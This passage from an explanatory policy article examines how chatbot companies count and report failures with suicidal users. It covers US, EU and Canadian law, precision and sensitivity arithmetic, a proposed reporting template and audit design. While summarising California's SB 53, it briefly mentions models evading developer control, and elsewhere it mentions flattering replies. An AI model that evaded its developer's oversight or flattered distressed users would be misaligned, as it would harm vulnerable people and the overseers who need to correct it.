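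The removal of the second count is a loss, because it was the only one that measured the chatbot's behavior rather than the user's distress. But it would have needed a careful definition, because standard advice is to ask a distressed person directly about suicide, and a chatbot that did so would have added to the total.

New York's companion law (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) requires a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law doesn't require companies to publish figures, so outsiders can try the protocol with test accounts but can't find out how often it fails with real users.

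The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

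It is unclear how far these duties extend to ordinary conversations. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation leaves such conversations largely uncovered. A request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the act, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not. By the same logic, the act could cover a search for a helpline number but not a long conversation about wanting to die.

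Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The European Commission says its new powers let it investigate these services and any "related system". This similar wording gives the argument some support but doesn't settle the question.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to September 30, 2026. A regulator can use that figure to check whether the service passes the 45 million threshold, but it is the wrong denominator for a rate of failures in chats because it counts search users.

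The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include a death or serious harm to a person's health that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to. A single death is enough, so the act avoids the problem of a high threshold. But the company has to judge whether its chatbot contributed. If about 2,000 of the chatbot's users would die by suicide each week even without it, the number of reports will depend mostly on how many deaths the company hears about and how it makes that judgement.

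In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software that its maker intends as a treatment. When one of the agency's advisory committees met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency had not authorized any. Medical device makers generally have to report deaths and serious injuries to which their devices may have contributed. The maker of a general chatbot has no such duty if it doesn't present the chatbot as a treatment, even if the chatbot has the same conversation with a user.

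In Canada, the Tumbler Ridge shooting led to calls for new rules. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to require risk assessments and published plans for reducing risks, with independent enforcement. They wrote that Canada was the only G7 country with neither a digital safety regulator nor an online harms law. They also warned against a "reporting-first approach", which they believe would raise privacy and constitutional concerns while neglecting how companies design their products. This objection applies more strongly to reports about individual users than to statistics about a whole service.

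### Deaths that happen one at a time

Laws on the most advanced AI models define their worst cases by the size of a single disaster. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve certain kinds of behavior, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control.

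A chatbot that raised the suicide risk of 1.2 billion users by 10% would cause nearly 11,000 more deaths a year. None of these deaths would count toward this definition, because each would be a separate incident and probably none would involve the listed behavior.

An earlier draft used the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of 100 people instead of 50, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Under that wording, a lawyer might have argued that releasing a harmful update and leaving it in place was one course of conduct. But the draft also required a "dangerous capability", and flattery would not fit that term well.

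SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents involving a single death or injury, but only if the harm results from loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to it, so this duty normally doesn't cover a suicide that follows a bad reply.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, which did not have to come from a single incident. But it covered only harm from weapons of mass destruction, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Most harmful conversations would be hard to fit into either category. When the governor signed the act that December, the state agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

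A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave out deaths that happen one at a time, as long as another law covers them. The obvious candidate in California is SB 243, but the reports it requires will count referrals, not deaths or failures.

### Why a count of referrals can't stand alone

If a company refers everyone its classifier flags, the number of true cases is

true cases = referrals × precision / sensitivity

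The table applies this formula to two invented companies that report the same number of referrals.

| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| True cases referred | 90,000 | 8,000 |
| True cases missed | 90,000 | about 900 |
| All true cases | 180,000 | about 8,900 |

C misses about a hundred times as many people as D, but their reports under SB 243 would contain the same number. Readers also need the total number of conversations at each company. If C has 1.8 billion conversations and D has 8.9 million, the problem occurs in 0.01% of C's conversations and 0.1% of D's, so it is ten times as common at D, even though D has far fewer cases.

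Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If C raised its detector's sensitivity from 50% to 90% at the same precision, its referrals would rise to 180,000, and its users could appear to be in more danger. If the detector broke, referrals would fall and the product would look safer. The total also depends on what is counted. For example, a count of Anthropic's crisis banners would include those shown to novelists.

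The labels in OpenAI's existing reports can mislead readers who don't know how they are defined. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can produce several counted actions, such as removing the content and closing the account. The company also records warnings to users in the category for suspending the service, so someone who read only the totals could mistake warnings for suspensions.

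### A minimum report

A useful report has to give readers enough information to recalculate its main result. The table shows the fields it needs, with invented entries for a chatbot that handles 13 billion conversations in three months. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of a failure | The user discloses suicidal thoughts, and neither the chatbot nor the app offers crisis resources |
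| Coverage | All countries and models, July to September; temporary chats left out |
| Denominators | 13 billion conversations; 1.1 billion users |
| Conversations flagged for suicidal thoughts | 24.7 million |
| Precision | 47% (45% to 49%) |
| Sensitivity | 90% (80% to 96%) |
| Estimated true disclosures | 13 million (12 to 15 million) |
| Failures among flagged disclosures | 1% (0.7% to 1.4%) |
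| Failures among missed disclosures | 20% (10% to 35%) |
| Different users affected by a failure | 300,000 |
| Actions taken | Helpline links, human reviews, notices to contacts and police referrals, with the errors found in each |
| Method | Version 3, with the version 2 result for the same months |

The separate failure rates for flagged and missed disclosures are essential. The classifier catches about 11.6 million disclosures, and 1% of them, or 116,000, end in a failure. It misses about 1.3 million, and because those users see no automatic banner, the failure rate among them could be much higher. A rate of 20% would add another 260,000 failures. In that case, a company that reported only on flagged conversations would leave out more than two thirds of all failures.

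The number of different users affected shows how much the failures cluster. A company should also report results separately for teenagers and any other group whose rates differ substantially.

To report trends, the company should commit in advance to a method and a publication schedule. When it changes the method, it should apply both the old and the new one to the same period. Suppose the old method finds disclosures in 0.10% of conversations in spring and 0.09% in summer, while a new, broader method finds them in 0.14% in summer. A reader who saw only the 0.10% and the 0.14% would conclude that disclosures had become 40% more common, although the old method shows a 10% fall.

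A reported change in the failure rate needs its own confidence interval. If reviewers find 40 failures among 4,000 disclosures in one quarter and 32 among 4,000 in the next, the rate has apparently fallen by 20%. But the 95% interval for that change runs from a 50% fall to a 27% rise, so the company would have no good evidence of improvement.

### The case for regular publication, and the objections

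In October 2025, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, called for the company to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. In a New York Times essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do this for other safety problems. He welcomed OpenAI's figures on psychosis and suicidal thoughts as a small step, but criticized the company for leaving out earlier figures that could show whether things had improved.

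In a post that Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler also warned that companies would be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively" on them. A fixed reporting schedule would reduce this problem because a company would have to publish results from bad quarters too.

Three former officials of US consumer protection agencies made a similar argument in a 2025 Georgetown Law brief. They wrote that occasional blog posts with "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" are not enough, and called for consistent criteria and measurements over time. They also asked why OpenAI had reported on psychosis and self-harm but not on substance abuse. A regulator could decide which categories companies must report.

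OpenAI has warned that its definitions and methods will change, and poor definitions should be replaced. When a definition or method changes, a company should publish the old and new results side by side, and it should still publish often.

OpenAI also cautions in its report under the DSA that differences between services can make their data hard to compare. A regulator could partly solve this problem by giving every company the same thousand test conversations to label. If one company's classifier flagged 50 of them and another's flagged 80, readers would know that the second used a broader definition or made more false alarms, and expert labels of the same conversations would show which. This wouldn't remove real differences between the companies' users, so the report also needs failure rates among people in distress.

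Privacy is a weak objection to publishing totals, though a much stronger one to sharing conversations. Reporting that 0.15% of 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning reveals nothing about any of them. Reporting two police referrals in a small town might reveal something about the people involved, so companies could combine or withhold counts below ten. Full conversations can identify a person even without a name, because people mention their jobs, relatives and illnesses. When the New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations in its copyright lawsuit, OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy. In November 2025, a judge ordered the company to hand them over with identifying details removed.

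Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish their figures. The first to publish gets headlines about a million suicidal users, which a competitor with worse figures avoids by publishing nothing. A legal duty on every large company to publish would remove that disadvantage.

### Audits and access to conversations

Even when a company's report is complete, an auditor needs access to the company's chatbot conversations to confirm its count of real failures. Outsiders can test the chatbot with their own prompts or replay public conversations such as those in WildChat, but neither method can confirm that count.

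An auditor can check precision fairly easily by having experts label a random sample of flagged conversations. If a company reports 47% precision but the experts find that only 140 of 400 sampled conversations, or 35%, are true cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 40%. Either the company's figure is too high or its definition of a true case differs from the experts'.

Sensitivity is much harder to check. In the example report, the classifier misses one disclosure in every 10,000 unflagged conversations, so an auditor who read 30,000 of them would expect to find only three. Stratified sampling based on a different classifier's scores would find more.

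The auditor could also have testers write 500 conversations that disclose suicidal thoughts and send them through ordinary accounts. The company must not know which accounts these are. If its classifier caught 450 of the conversations, its sensitivity for such conversations would be between about 87% and 93%. Real disclosures may be vaguer than invented ones, so the test would be better for checking whether the system works at all than for estimating its sensitivity in real use.

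The DSA requires very large services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. As Vermeulen and Lemoine explain, approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's measures against them are adequate. The group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers without that approval have a right only to publicly accessible data, which will be of little use for studying private chats. If the chat function falls outside the designation, OpenAI could contest requests for data about conversations.

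The audited company pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Georgetown Law recommends that government agencies carry out the audits or at least be able to review them. A regulator could also choose the auditor and bill the company.

Auditors could read conversations on the company's secure systems, under the same confidentiality rules as its own reviewers, and take away only labels and totals. They should draw the sample themselves, since a company that chose the conversations could leave out the worst ones. The company would have to keep the sample until the audit was finished, even if it normally deletes conversations sooner. It would also have to tell users that a small random share of their chats may be kept and read for audits.
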